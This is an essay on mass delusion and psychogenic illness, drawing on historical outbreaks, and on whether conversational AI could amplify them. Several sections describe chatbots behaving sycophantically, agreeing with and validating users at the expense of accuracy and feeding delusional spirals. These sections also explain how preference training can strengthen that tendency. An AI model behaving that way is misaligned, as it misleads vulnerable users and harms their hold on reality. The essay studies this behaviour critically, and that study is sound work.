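# Could conversational AI amplify mass delusions and outbreaks of psychogenic illness?

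## Mass delusion, psychogenic illness and what a chatbot might add

Groups of people sometimes come to share a false belief, or fall ill together with symptoms that doctors can't trace to an infection, poison or other physical cause. Such episodes have long been recorded in convents, factories and schools, and most explanations involve suggestion and contact between people who know one another. People now also have contact with chatbots, which answer at any hour, adapt to the user and tend to agree with what the user writes. Psychiatrists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether chatbots could start such an episode or speed up one already under way.

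This question is hard to answer because the terms for these episodes ("mass hysteria", "mass psychosis", "mass delusion") overlap, and because some of the best-known episodes were much smaller or odder than the textbook version.

### Four terms

In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that resists contrary evidence and is not ordinary in the person's culture. A man with the Capgras delusion, for example, believes that a near-identical impostor has replaced his wife, and nothing she or anyone else tells him changes his mind. In practice, the line between delusions and other beliefs is unclear. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who has treated people with delusions for decades, puts less weight on what people believe than on how convinced they are, how much of the day the belief takes up, and whether they feel driven to act on it (*Delusions, Conspiracies,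 and False Beliefs*, 2026).

Mass delusion is a sociological term for a false belief that spreads through a group. The term implies nothing about the mental health of the people who hold the belief. One example is the belief that 5G phone networks caused COVID-19, which led some people to set fire to phone masts.

Mass psychogenic illness is the spread of real symptoms through a group without an infection, toxin or other physical cause. In 1974, Stahl and Lebedun described a typical outbreak. Workers at a data centre in a university town in the American Midwest smelled what they thought was a gas, and ten of them went to hospital with dizziness, fainting, nausea and vomiting. Tests of the building found no gas.

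The symptoms in such outbreaks are real and involuntary. A frightened person breathes fast, which lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood and can cause light-headedness, tingling or fainting. Expectation alone can also cause symptoms, which doctors call the nocebo effect. Someone who expects a pill to cause a headache, for example, may get one from a sugar pill. When Timothy Jones of the Tennessee Department of Health compiled the symptoms from nine outbreaks, headache was the most common, at 67% of patients, followed by dizziness at 46% and nausea at 41%. Anxiety causes all of these, but so do many poisons, so doctors diagnose psychogenic illness by ruling out other causes, and the diagnosis often stays in dispute. Some researchers have proposed it for "Havana syndrome", the illness that struck staff at the US embassy in Cuba, while some officials have blamed a microwave attack. As of January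 2026, Pierre noted, nobody had found the cause.

Folie à deux, French for "madness of two", is a delusion that one person adopts from someone they are close to. Pierre (2026), in *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause “Digital Folie à Deux”*, recalls a woman and her ten-year-old son who entered hospital together, both with paranoid delusions. The mother had schizophrenia, and her delusions grew out of her own inner experiences. The son had few contacts besides her and no real symptoms of mental illness. He trusted his mother and repeated what she had told him. The traditional treatment is to separate the impressionable partner from the one with the original delusion.

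Mass delusion, mass psychogenic illness and folie à deux can all involve social contagion, the spread of beliefs, behaviour or symptoms through contact with people who already have them.

### Why a belief that many people share is usually not a delusion

American psychiatrists diagnose from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. The glossary of its fifth edition does not count a belief as a delusion if other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept it, and gives articles of religious faith as an example. This keeps psychiatrists from diagnosing people as delusional for sharing their community's religion, but it also means that a false belief can stop counting as a delusion if enough people around the person come to accept it.

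In *When Are Conspiracy Beliefs Pathological?*, Pierre (2025) objects more broadly to diagnosing crowds, calling it a "pet peeve" when people describe conspiracy theories and other ideological beliefs as "mass psychosis" or "mass delusion". (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and delusions are one of its main signs.) He argues that delusions are usually about the believer, whereas conspiracy theories are usually about world events and occasionally turn out to be true. Surveys consistently find that most people believe at least one conspiracy theory, so such belief is a poor sign of mental illness. Believers do show biases, such as favouring evidence for what they already think, but so does everyone else to some degree. Pierre puts more of the blame on mistrust of authoritative sources and on the misinformation available to people who have stopped trusting them. He told his university,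 UCSF (2025), that headlines about mass delusion often imply that believers are mentally ill, stupid or brainwashed.

In *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024) dispute the line he draws. They agree that conspiracy beliefs are within the normal range, but they think delusions on a single theme, including Capgras, are too. Conspiracy believers can be just as resistant to counter-evidence, and their beliefs can be just as bizarre. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett grant that conspiracy theories circulate socially in a way that delusions mostly do not. But they find the contrast less sharp than it looks, and they deny it shows that delusions involve a malfunction and conspiracy beliefs do not. Folie à deux poses a different problem for the handbook, because if two people can share a delusion, it is unclear why thirty could not.

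Pierre seems right not to treat mass delusion as a psychiatric diagnosis. The people who burned phone masts were probably not having thousands of simultaneous psychotic episodes, and the term "mass delusion" is usable only if readers don't take it as a diagnosis. But the boundary between delusion and shared belief is less stable than it was because, as Pierre points out, the internet has made it easy to find a subculture that supports even the most fringe belief. A belief could begin as one patient's delusion, gain adherents online and no longer be diagnosed as a delusion, without becoming any truer. Hospital diagnoses would be a poor way to count such cases.

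Researchers who study chatbots also use the term "AI-associated delusion" for a delusion whose onset, content or worsening has some link to chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise from training without developers intending it. A chatbot starts as a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by scoring each answer, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. If people tend to prefer answers that tell them they are right, telling them so will raise an answer's score.

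Even a small bonus for agreement can matter a great deal. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the person judging them, and judges pick that one 55% of the time. In the usual model, the probability of picking an answer is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its lead in score over the alternative, so a 55% preference means a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A standard form of training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(d/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 88% of the time. The 55% is hypothetical, but this kind of optimisation generally amplifies such preferences.

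Developers can counter this, for instance by telling judges to reward accuracy, but that works best when judges can check the answer. They can check little in a user's theory of consciousness or a hunch about their own destiny.

Pierre has read the chat logs of people who developed delusional thinking while talking to chatbots. Typically, Pierre reports, the chatbot validates whatever the user writes, adds more in the same vein and offers to "go deeper". Users stay in very long conversations, argue their way past the chatbot's cautions and sometimes treat it as a god. The result is a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief. Pierre compares this with folie à deux, but with a reservation. The ten-year-old took on a delusion his mother already had, while the user and the chatbot develop the delusion together, and neither is clearly its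 original source. Because this is one clinician's reading of conversations that had already gone wrong, it shows what a spiral looks like but provides little evidence of how often one happens.

Memory and personalisation could make sycophancy more potent. Without memory, the user has to argue the case again in each new conversation, whereas a chatbot with memory can take an earlier speculation as its starting premise. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, treat a chatbot's output as testimony, which people weigh by how much they trust the source, and suggest that persona, memory and warmth might all add to that weight. But agreement from a chatbot that would have agreed either way is not evidence. A user who is 20% sure of an idea and mistakenly lets each round of such agreement double the odds will be 80% sure after four rounds, with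 no more evidence than before. Memory can also become part of the delusion. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a man who came to believe he had helped create a sentient AI after ChatGPT began referring to his earlier conversations, a feature that OpenAI had introduced during those same weeks.

### Three questions, and two ways to spread

None of this yet amounts to a mass delusion. To get from one user's spiral to an epidemic, the answer to each of these would have to be yes:

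1. Does the influence create or strengthen a false belief or symptom in one person?
2. Do many people get the same one?
3. Do they pass it on and keep it?

Evidence about one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others. A hospital case, however alarming, concerns one person. A false claim that a chatbot repeats to a million users might reach them all and be forgotten by the following week.

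Epidemiologists have a distinction that helps here. In common-source spread, one source affects many people separately, as a contaminated well does. In person-to-person spread, each affected person affects others, as with influenza. The arithmetic differs. Cases from a well depend on how many people drink and how likely a drinker is to fall ill, and new cases stop once somebody closes the well. With influenza, everything turns on how many others each patient infects: if the average stays above one the outbreak grows, if it stays below one the outbreak dies out, and once the virus is circulating it makes little difference what happens to the first patient. (Beliefs can be harder to catch than influenza, since people may adopt one only after meeting it from several sources, which sociologists call complex contagion.)

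A chatbot resembles a shared well in that one company's model serves a vast number of people who never meet. But contaminated water gives everyone the same disease, while a chatbot that adapts to its user may give each person a more elaborate version of what that person already believed. The more closely it follows each user's beliefs, the more separate delusions it would produce and the less they would have in common. Pollak and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they imagine shared reality breaking up into innumerable bubbles of one person and one AI, each with its own criteria for truth.

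However, all those conversations draw on the same few models, and the delusions in clinical reports do have recurring themes, especially the belief that the AI is conscious or all-knowing. Pollak and colleagues regard the clinical cases as sentinel events, early and visible signs of a milder change across the population. They may be right, but we can't tell from the hospital cases, because the same cases would appear if only a small number of people had developed severe delusions.

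### Two famous episodes and their revisions

Past episodes are the obvious place to look for how shared beliefs behave, but the people who retell them often have reasons to exaggerate them.

On 30 October 1938 the American radio network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian landing in New Jersey partly as news bulletins. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the standard study of the broadcast, the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about six million people heard the programme and that it frightened or disturbed some 1.2 million of them. Time's review of the book, *Anatomy of a Panic*, misreported the 1.2 million as the number of listeners who ran for the exits, looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

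The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow reviewed the evidence for the seventy-fifth anniversary of Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast. In a passage that Poynter (2013) quotes, they judged the panic that night "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable" and wrote that the play fooled almost nobody. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found that only about 2% were listening to Welles. The stories of panic in the streets came from newspapers. According to the University of Maine's *‘War of the Worlds’ anniversary a timeless reminder of fact vs. fiction*, the papers wanted to discredit radio and win back advertisers.

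Some of the revision's evidence for a small audience comes from a survey that CBS ordered within hours of the broadcast. Socolow's *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* describes how the CBS executive Frank Stanton telephoned his friend, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, about it. The results relieved the network's executives. CBS had as much to gain from a small panic as the newspapers had from a large one, and scholars cannot check the raw data, if they still exist. "Almost nobody" is therefore probably stronger than the evidence allows. Still, even by Cantril's figures, about four in five listeners were not frightened, and the scare had a common source and lasted only an evening.

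The other classic study concerns whether people keep a false belief after events refute it. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover. Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), became a founding text for the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with the facts. They reported that the group showed little interest in recruiting before the date, but that when no flood came, its committed members believed more firmly and began to seek converts.

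*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute nearly all of this. Martin's circle had been recruiting for months. Her chief follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had published her warnings in a UFO magazine and announced a book. The psychologists also seem to have scored the same behaviour differently depending on the date. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. *When Prophecy Fails* counts this as part of a period of minimal recruiting, but uses a comparable session with an air force sergeant on 18 December to illustrate the group's energetic efforts.

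The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Outside, he confessed to a crisis of faith, and Laughead responded with a speech about having given up too much to doubt, which the researchers took as confirmation of their theory. Riecken then went back in, declared his doubts gone, and watched Martin brighten and write out the message that the group's goodness had called off the flood. Another observer, Liz Williams, had introduced herself with an invented dream about being rescued from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. By one count in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the membership. The worry about chatbots is uncomfortably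 similar, because they too could surround believers with agreement that is worth nothing as evidence.

The group dissolved afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defends the prediction in the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, that did not recruit more after a failed prophecy and in some cases recruited less.

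Kelly's case on the recruiting and the interference looks solid. His claim that belief collapsed depends on counting only belief in the flood prophecy and in the message that explained its failure, and he concedes that members held on to these for a few days. Martin's remark to the magazine could also be read as another reinterpretation. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure, and he doubts that the study's flaws do much to undermine the idea of cognitive dissonance. Martin went on channelling extraterrestrials for decades under the name Sister Thedra. The prediction was gone within months, but she kept the outlook behind it for the rest of her life. A study of whether chatbot users keep their beliefs could get opposite answers depending on whether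 it measured specific predictions or the outlook behind them.

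## Illness without a physical cause in a textile mill and a school

The dispute over what Martin's followers still believed in 1955 shows how hard it is to measure belief. Illness leaves better records, because sick people go to hospital and investigators can test their blood and the air around them. Records of two American outbreaks, in a textile mill in 1962 and a high school in 1998, show something about how symptoms spread from person to person.

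### The "June bug" of 1962

Workers in the dressmaking department of a mill in the American South began to feel sick, weak and numb. They blamed bites from an insect they thought had arrived in a shipment of material from abroad. Sixty-two people fell ill, 59 of them women, and the plant shut down. Entomologists and industrial hygienists searched the building and doctors examined the workers, but none of them found an insect or a chemical that could have produced the symptoms (recounted in Colligan, Urtes and colleagues, 1979, *An Investigation of Apparent Mass Psychogenic Illness in an Electronics Plant*). Some workers may have been bitten, but not everyone who fell ill was.

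The sociologists Alan Kerckhoff and Kurt Back then surveyed the workforce. Workers who fell ill had worked more overtime in the previous year and had less faith in their supervisors than those who stayed well. They were also more likely to be their family's only earner and to have a large family. Kerckhoff and Back concluded that different kinds of strain could add up to make a person more likely to fall ill.

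They also asked workers to name their three best friends. Many of the sick named one another, but only one of the first six women to fall ill appeared on anybody's list. Kerckhoff and Back reasoned that other people might think the symptoms odd, so the first to show them would tend to be women with few friends whose opinion could hold them back. Once several people were ill, the symptoms seemed less odd, and women with more friends began to have them too. The illness then spread through groups of friends at increasing speed. This resembles complex contagion, in that the better-connected women fell ill only after others had.

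The six women did have regular contact with others, however. Kerckhoff and Back had also asked people whom they ate with, worked beside and shared a car with, and people named the first six more often than any other group of women. Granovetter (1973) used this finding in *The Strength of Weak Ties* to support his argument that acquaintances spread things further than close friends do, because close friends mostly know the same people. He called the finding inconclusive, which seems fair for a sample of six.

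The friendship map is weaker evidence of contagion than it first appears. Nearly all of the sick worked the first shift, and 58 of the 62 worked in the same area. People make friends with those they work beside, so a real insect or fume in that area would also have made groups of friends sick. Kerckhoff and Back asked their questions after the outbreak, when being ill together might already have made people friends. The order of the cases is harder to explain physically, since an insect would not bite people without friends first, but the evidence for that order is again only six women. And 50 of the cases came on two consecutive days, just after the news media had taken up the story. The illness may have spread partly from friend to friend and partly from a common source, the news.

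### Tennessee, 1998

On 12 November 1998, about 15 minutes after arriving at Warren County High School in McMinnville, Tennessee, a teacher noticed a smell like petrol in her classroom. She soon had a headache, felt sick and dizzy and was short of breath, and several of her students began to feel the same. More students reported symptoms as the room emptied, and someone sounded the fire alarm. Many of the school's 1,825 students stood outside and watched as firefighters, police and medics arrived from three counties and ambulances took away the teacher and some of her class. A hundred people went to the emergency room that day, including a relative who had come to pick up a child, and 38 stayed overnight.

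The fire department, the gas company and state safety inspectors found nothing wrong, and the school reopened on Monday. On Tuesday morning several students became ill enough that ambulances were called. The school closed again, and another 71 people went to the emergency room.

*Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues, 2000) describes the investigation that followed, by 12 government agencies, eight laboratories and seven private consulting groups. Investigators took more than 220 air samples, drilled cores in and around the school, surveyed the area from the air and explored nearby caves. Laboratories tested blood from 98 people and urine from 100 for solvents, pesticides, mercury and other poisons, but neither these tests nor the environmental investigation explained the illness.

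The pattern of cases is more informative than the negative tests. In the first wave, people fell ill in 36 classrooms with several independent air systems. Four people became ill at home, and two while visiting students in hospital. Between them, the sick used more than 30 words for the smell and placed it in more than 31 parts of the school.

A month later the investigators gave a questionnaire to 284 students in 16 classrooms, of whom 71 had been ill. Girls had been ill about 2.4 times as often as boys. Three other answers also went with illness:

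| Student's answer | Ill, among those who said yes | Ill, among those who said no | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed an unusual odour | 49% | 14% | 3.5 |
| Knew that a classmate was ill | 46% | 13% | 3.4 |
| Saw another person ill | 40% | 16% | 2.4 |

These ratios alone don't rule out a gas leak. If gas had leaked into one classroom, the students there would have smelled something, fallen ill and seen their classmates fall ill. Students who had been to hospital also had a month before the questionnaire to find out who else had gone, and good reason to do so. The stronger evidence against a leak is that students' risk didn't depend on where they had been before the alarm, when a leak should have made their location matter a great deal.

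### Sirens, closures and reopenings

According to Jones and colleagues, a wave of psychogenic illness often follows a conspicuous emergency response or the group being brought back together. Both happened at the school in McMinnville. They also think intense press coverage probably raised anxiety and may have contributed to the second wave. These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from one school how much the emergency response mattered, because nobody knows how many students would have fallen ill if it had been less conspicuous.

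Colligan and colleagues investigated an outbreak at an electronics plant in a Midwestern city that closed and reopened several times. On a Wednesday morning, a woman assembling switches nearly fainted, and the worker helping her to the first-aid room slumped to the floor. By 11:15, ambulances had taken about 20 women to hospital, and managers evacuated the building. The afternoon shift came in at three o'clock and worked in the same rooms without trouble. On Friday, about 45 women on the morning shift fell ill and the plant closed. A consultant then found a sizeable propane leak, which seemed a believable cause. The company repaired the leak and reopened the plant, but within hours some 30 women were ill again.

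So finding and fixing a believable cause was not enough. Before the next reopening, managers altered the ventilation and went over the test results with the union, and workers could choose whether to come back. This time a week passed without illness. Then visits to the first-aid room began to rise, and the regional safety office posted an "Imminent Danger" notice, which closed the plant again. The office withdrew the notice three days later, the plant reopened, and the illness did not return. So much had changed by then that it is hard to credit any one change with ending the outbreak.

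In McMinnville, three senior state health officials had each suggested a psychogenic cause before the full investigation began, but officials never said so publicly. They announced that the tests were normal and the school was safe, and the outbreak subsided. The closures had led to the loss of 18,000 person-days of school and work, and medical charges came to more than $93,000. More than a month later, the local media were still reporting on people with headaches and on rumours of a cover-up. Jones and colleagues observe that a vigorous search can feed such rumours because people take it as a sign that there is something to find. Taking more samples also makes a false positive more likely, which someone then has to explain to frightened parents.

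In an accompanying editorial, *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness* (2000), the psychiatrist Simon Wessely wrote that a firm public statement of a psychological cause would probably limit the spread but might alienate people who were already ill. Some of them might then stay ill, because only continued symptoms could prove to doubters that the symptoms were genuine. Wessely acknowledged that there was little evidence to guide any of these decisions.

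### What the spread needed

Both outbreaks began with a threat that people found believable. Wessely quotes a doctor who ended a 1787 epidemic among mill workers in Lancashire, England, by declaring it "merely nervous, easily cured and not introduced by the cotton". The workers of 1962 also blamed something that had arrived with the cloth. Wessely points out that people once feared demons where they now fear chemicals and viruses, and that gas is a believable cause partly because chemical disasters such as the one at Bhopal in India have happened.

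*Psychogenic epidemics and work* (1984), a review of workplace outbreaks, describes what happens next. A sense of threat puts the body into a state of arousal. The person looks for the cause of the pounding heart or dizziness, settles on the gas or the insect, and passes that explanation on to friends and workmates.

The evidence that stress is necessary comes mostly from factories. Colligan and Murphy (1979), in *Mass psychogenic illness in organization*, reviewed 16 outbreaks, seven in workplaces and nine in schools, and identified repetitive work at a fixed pace, unwanted overtime and bad relations with management as sources of stress. At the electronics plant, too, workers who fell ill reported heavier workloads and more conflict with supervisors than those who stayed well. But only 81 of about 150 questionnaires came back, and the researchers relaxed the usual statistical standards to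 avoid missing anything. People who have just collapsed at work may also judge their supervisors more harshly than they did before. The Tennessee investigators did not report measuring stress. Stress probably matters, but many stressful workplaces never have an outbreak.

The friendship data and the questionnaire provide somewhat better evidence that a close group and the sight of sick people contribute, though neither seems necessary in every case. Of the 71 students in the Tennessee sample who had been ill, 29 said they had not seen anyone else ill. Hearing about the illness may have been enough for some of them.

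### When the diagnosis may be wrong

Investigators who diagnose psychogenic illness by elimination can miss a physical cause if they look too late or for the wrong substance. Case (1980), in *Mass Psychogenic Illness*, made this objection on behalf of women who assembled electronics in California. In May 1979, workers at Verbatim, a computer-parts maker, saw a haze over their work station and became dizzy and sick, and 35 of them went to a clinic. Managers had declared the building safe by noon, but nobody sampled the air until half past one. A government doctor later judged mass psychogenic illness the most likely explanation. Case argued that safety limits for single chemicals are a poor guide to the risk of breathing several at once, and that the diagnosis "lets industry off the hook" and is given overwhelmingly to women.

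Colligan and colleagues' account of the electronics plant unintentionally gives her some support. Four of six air samples taken near a dip tank were over the legal limit for methanol, and the highest was more than three times the limit. Yet the researchers later write that methanol never exceeded recommended safe levels, so a reader who saw only that statement would think the air had been cleaner than it was. Methanol can cause blurred vision, which a quarter of the women who returned the questionnaire reported, and a surprising number of the sick compared the feeling to being drunk. The researchers' conclusion may still be right, because the available blood tests from the third wave, on 28 workers, were negative for methanol, and methanol poisoning by inhalation is very rare.

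A real trigger and a psychogenic outbreak can also occur together. In the Tennessee teacher's classroom, several floor drains had lost the water that keeps gas from rising into the room, and staff refilled them after the first day. Drain gas might well explain the first smell, but it could hardly explain illness in 36 classrooms. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to rule out an undetected toxic exposure beyond doubt.

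The Iranian case is much more disputed. On 30 November 2022, during the protests that followed the death in custody of a young woman, Mahsa Amini, girls at a school in Qom smelled what they took for poisonous gas, and 18 of them went to hospital. Two weeks later it happened again at the same school. By May 2023, hundreds of such incidents had been reported, nearly all at girls' schools, and one state-affiliated news agency wrote that 13,000 students had been treated.

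Officials' explanations kept changing. The health minister spoke of a mild poison, his deputy attributed about 90% of cases to stress, and the police announced more than 100 arrests. In late April the intelligence ministry reported finding no toxic substance. It accused foreign enemies and the Western media of stirring up fear, according to DW's *Iran denies wave of school poisonings, blames 'enemies'* (2023). The Iran Times noted that the ministry had not disclosed how many schools its investigators visited or how many of those schools they had samples from.

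Bartholomew (2023), who has written widely on psychogenic outbreaks, argued in *Iranian Schoolgirl “Chemical Attacks”* that the cause was psychogenic. He pointed out that no toxin had turned up, nobody had died, and nearly all the victims were girls who recovered quickly. In similar outbreaks in Afghanistan between 2009 and 2016, girls at dozens of schools fell ill in what looked like gas attacks by the Taliban, but investigations by the World Health Organization and others found no poison. In the West Bank in 1983, nearly a thousand Palestinian schoolgirls fell ill in an outbreak that began with the smell of a dirty latrine. An Israeli newspaper made it worse by wrongly reporting that some had gone blind.

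Other researchers thought the psychogenic explanation was premature. *Suspected Iran schoolgirl poisonings* (Catanzaro, 2023), published in *Nature*, reported their views. The toxicologist Alastair Hay, who had seen blood results from some of the girls, didn't rule out the psychogenic explanation but warned that routine blood tests don't screen for every poison. The epidemiologist Ali Arab called the explanation "absurd", given the videos of girls with physical symptoms. Orkideh Behrouzan, a physician and anthropologist, thought it was dangerous to propose before anyone had ruled out physical causes.

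The fullest investigation so far is a Stanford study, *Open-Source Investigation of the 2022-2023 Reported Poisonings of Schoolgirls in Iran* (Ulbricht and Weiner, 2025). Ulbricht and Weiner compiled files on 32 incidents and concentrated on the 13 with the best evidence, each with at least one video they could match to a location and at least three reliable reports. They conclude that the cause was probably physical and doubt that hysteria explains the great majority of incidents, but acknowledge that uncertainty remains. Some of the first girls affected in Qom still had trouble walking days later, which doesn't fit well with the quick recoveries Bartholomew describes.

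Video can show that girls were coughing and struggling to walk, but not why, and psychogenic symptoms would look much the same on film. Meeting the standard that Ulbricht and Weiner used to choose their 13 cases is therefore good evidence that an incident happened, but much weaker evidence of what caused it. They also worked only from published material. Bartholomew's precedents don't settle the cause either, because the repression that put Iranian girls under the kind of stress that precedes psychogenic outbreaks also gave some people a motive to attack them. An irritant released in a few schools, followed by fear in many more, would fit much of the evidence on both sides.

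Iran had no inquiry like McMinnville's, with prompt air samples, broad toxicology and a survey to test whether illness depended on where a girl was or on her contact with others who were ill. Without one, the Iranian cases are neither a reliable example of mass psychogenic illness nor proven poisonings.

### What a chatbot could add

A chatbot could supply a believable threat more easily than it could the other conditions for spread. A student who has a headache and has heard talk of gas can describe both to a chatbot and get a fluent list of gases that cause headaches. A sycophantic chatbot would tend to support whatever the student already suspected, including a cover-up. If several hundred students asked the same model the same question, many of them might come away with the same named poison, whereas the students in McMinnville didn't agree on what they had smelled. The explanation would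 then have spread from a common source, much as it did through the news coverage at the mill.

The other conditions are harder for a chatbot to meet. It may reach users who are already under stress, but it doesn't put them on the same assembly line or let them watch a friend collapse. Video may partly replace being in the room, as later outbreaks of tic-like behaviour suggest. The first six women to fall ill at the mill had few close friends to hold them back, which may also be true of some people who spend their evenings talking to a chatbot. But the women ate, worked and travelled with many others who could see that they were ill. Someone who becomes ill alone at a keyboard has far fewer people to pass the illness to.

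On this evidence, a chatbot is more likely to worsen an outbreak in a school or factory than to start one among strangers. It could also do harm by being too reassuring. On the first morning in McMinnville, nobody knew whether there was gas in the building, so a chatbot would have had no basis for telling students they were only anxious.

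## Tic-like behaviour spread through social media

Most of the people who fell ill at the mill and in McMinnville shared a building with others who were ill. But from 2019, neurologists in several countries saw young people who had never met but who jerked their arms, threw things and shouted insults in strikingly similar ways. Many had watched online videos of someone doing the same. A few years earlier, in a small town in upstate New York, doctors had suspected that symptoms could spread through a screen.

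### Le Roy, 2011–2012

In the autumn of 2011, several girls at Le Roy Junior-Senior High School developed tics, which are sudden, repeated movements or sounds. Some also had verbal outbursts, trouble speaking or what looked like seizures. Twelve girls had symptoms by mid-December. By the following June the total had reached 20: 18 girls and one boy from the school, and a nurse in her thirties.

Owens's *Three of the original 12 students with tic-like symptoms in Le Roy* summarises the state health department's report on the first 12 students. Three had a history of tics, including one with Tourette syndrome, a condition that begins in childhood and causes both movements and sounds. Doctors diagnosed eight others with conversion disorder, an older name for functional neurological disorder, in which people have real jerks, weakness or seizures without nervous system damage that would explain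 them. Eleven of the 12 were under significant stress. Laszlo Mechtler, a neurologist who treated many of the girls, made the diagnosis public in January 2012 and called the outbreak mass psychogenic illness. "The patient isn't faking it," he said, according to Newsday's *Upstate girls suffer unique condition*.

Many residents suspected poison. A train derailment in 1970 had spilled trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, about a mile and a half from the school, and some people wondered whether builders had used contaminated stone on the school grounds. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *LeRoy community voices concerns over student illnesses* (2012) covered a public meeting in February at which school officials tried to calm these fears. The environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich sent a researcher, who drew attention to the poor clean-up of the derailment site but eventually concluded that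 the site probably had nothing to do with the tics. Owens reported in *Le Roy district announces 'no health impact'* that consultants later tested the school's air, soil and water and found no trichloroethylene and no danger to health. They did find that the boiler chimney was too short and let unpleasant smells into the building.

Donna Goldstein and Kira Hall of the University of Colorado objected that neurologists had settled on a psychological cause too quickly. The University of Colorado Boulder's *‘Hysteria’ theory short on science* (2016) summarises their complaint that the diagnosis relied on outmoded psychology and dubious brain science. They have a point about the timing, since Mechtler announced the diagnosis months before the consultants finished. But the health department had stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the negative tests. The first 12 patients were all girls, their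 symptoms began at widely different times, and the school was the only environmental exposure they shared. Poison in the air or water would be unlikely to affect just a dozen girls over several months.

The role of the media is harder to judge. Jonathan Mink, a paediatric neurologist whose centre saw most of the patients, said in a talk that many of the girls had posted videos or detailed descriptions of their symptoms online, and suggested that this may have helped the symptoms to spread (Neurology Reviews, 2018). Twelve of the 20 patients were ill before the national television crews arrived, so the crews can't have started the outbreak, but they may have prolonged it. Doctors encouraged patients to stay away from the media, and most of those treated for conversion disorder were well by the end of the school year, though some would probably have recovered by then anyway.

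The nurse is the most interesting case because her only link to the students was reading about them on Facebook, according to The Week's *Is Facebook causing outbreaks of mass hysteria?*. But she lived in the same small town, where it must have been hard to avoid hearing about the tics in other ways. A single case like hers is weak evidence that symptoms can spread online between strangers.

### A YouTube channel and a clinic in Hanover

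Stronger evidence came from Germany. On 21 February 2019, Jan Zimmermann, aged 22, launched a YouTube channel called *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the head") about his life with Tourette syndrome. It gained a million subscribers in about three months and later passed two million. In May 2019, a Tourette clinic at Hannover Medical School saw the first of a series of patients whose symptoms closely resembled those in the videos.

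Kirsten Müller-Vahl, the psychiatrist and neurologist who examined them, believed they were part of an outbreak. In 2021, *Stop that! It's not Tourette's*, by Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues, described it as the first mass psychogenic illness to spread solely through social media, and called Zimmermann its "virtual" index case (the first known patient in an outbreak). Some patients shouted the same German phrases as he did, including the words for "flying sharks" and "you are ugly". They threw pens at school and dishes at home, and crushed eggs in the kitchen. None of them had met him, and they didn't know one another.

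In *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*, Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022) studied 32 of these patients in detail. Half were female, and the median age was 18. Doctors elsewhere had diagnosed 30 of them with tics or Tourette syndrome, and 20 had taken medication for it.

Tourette syndrome is more common in boys and usually begins in early childhood with simple tics of the face and head, such as blinking, which come and go over the years. In 27 of the 32 Hanover patients, the new behaviour began abruptly. It consisted mainly of complex movements of the arms and body, and of whole words and sentences. The average patient had about 19 complex vocal symptoms and only two simple ones, such as whistling. The behaviour often got worse in company, where tics usually lessen. In 25 patients it could stop completely for hours, for example while they were concentrating,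 relaxing or playing sport. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) summarises a later comparison with 1,032 Tourette patients, in which 97% of the Hanover group had obscene or socially inappropriate symptoms, against 28% of those with Tourette.

Other supposed differences are less reliable. Mink had ruled out true tics in Le Roy partly because the girls felt no urge beforehand and couldn't hold the movements back. In Hanover, 27 of the 32 patients reported a warning sensation, and 27 could suppress the behaviour for a time. Fifteen also met the criteria for Tourette syndrome, so a patient could have both conditions.

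### How good is the evidence of copying?

All 32 patients said they had watched *Gewitter im Kopf*, but this doesn't establish that the channel caused their symptoms because, as Gary and colleagues note, exposure to such videos was a condition for entering the study. With more than two million subscribers, the channel must also have had many young viewers who never developed symptoms.

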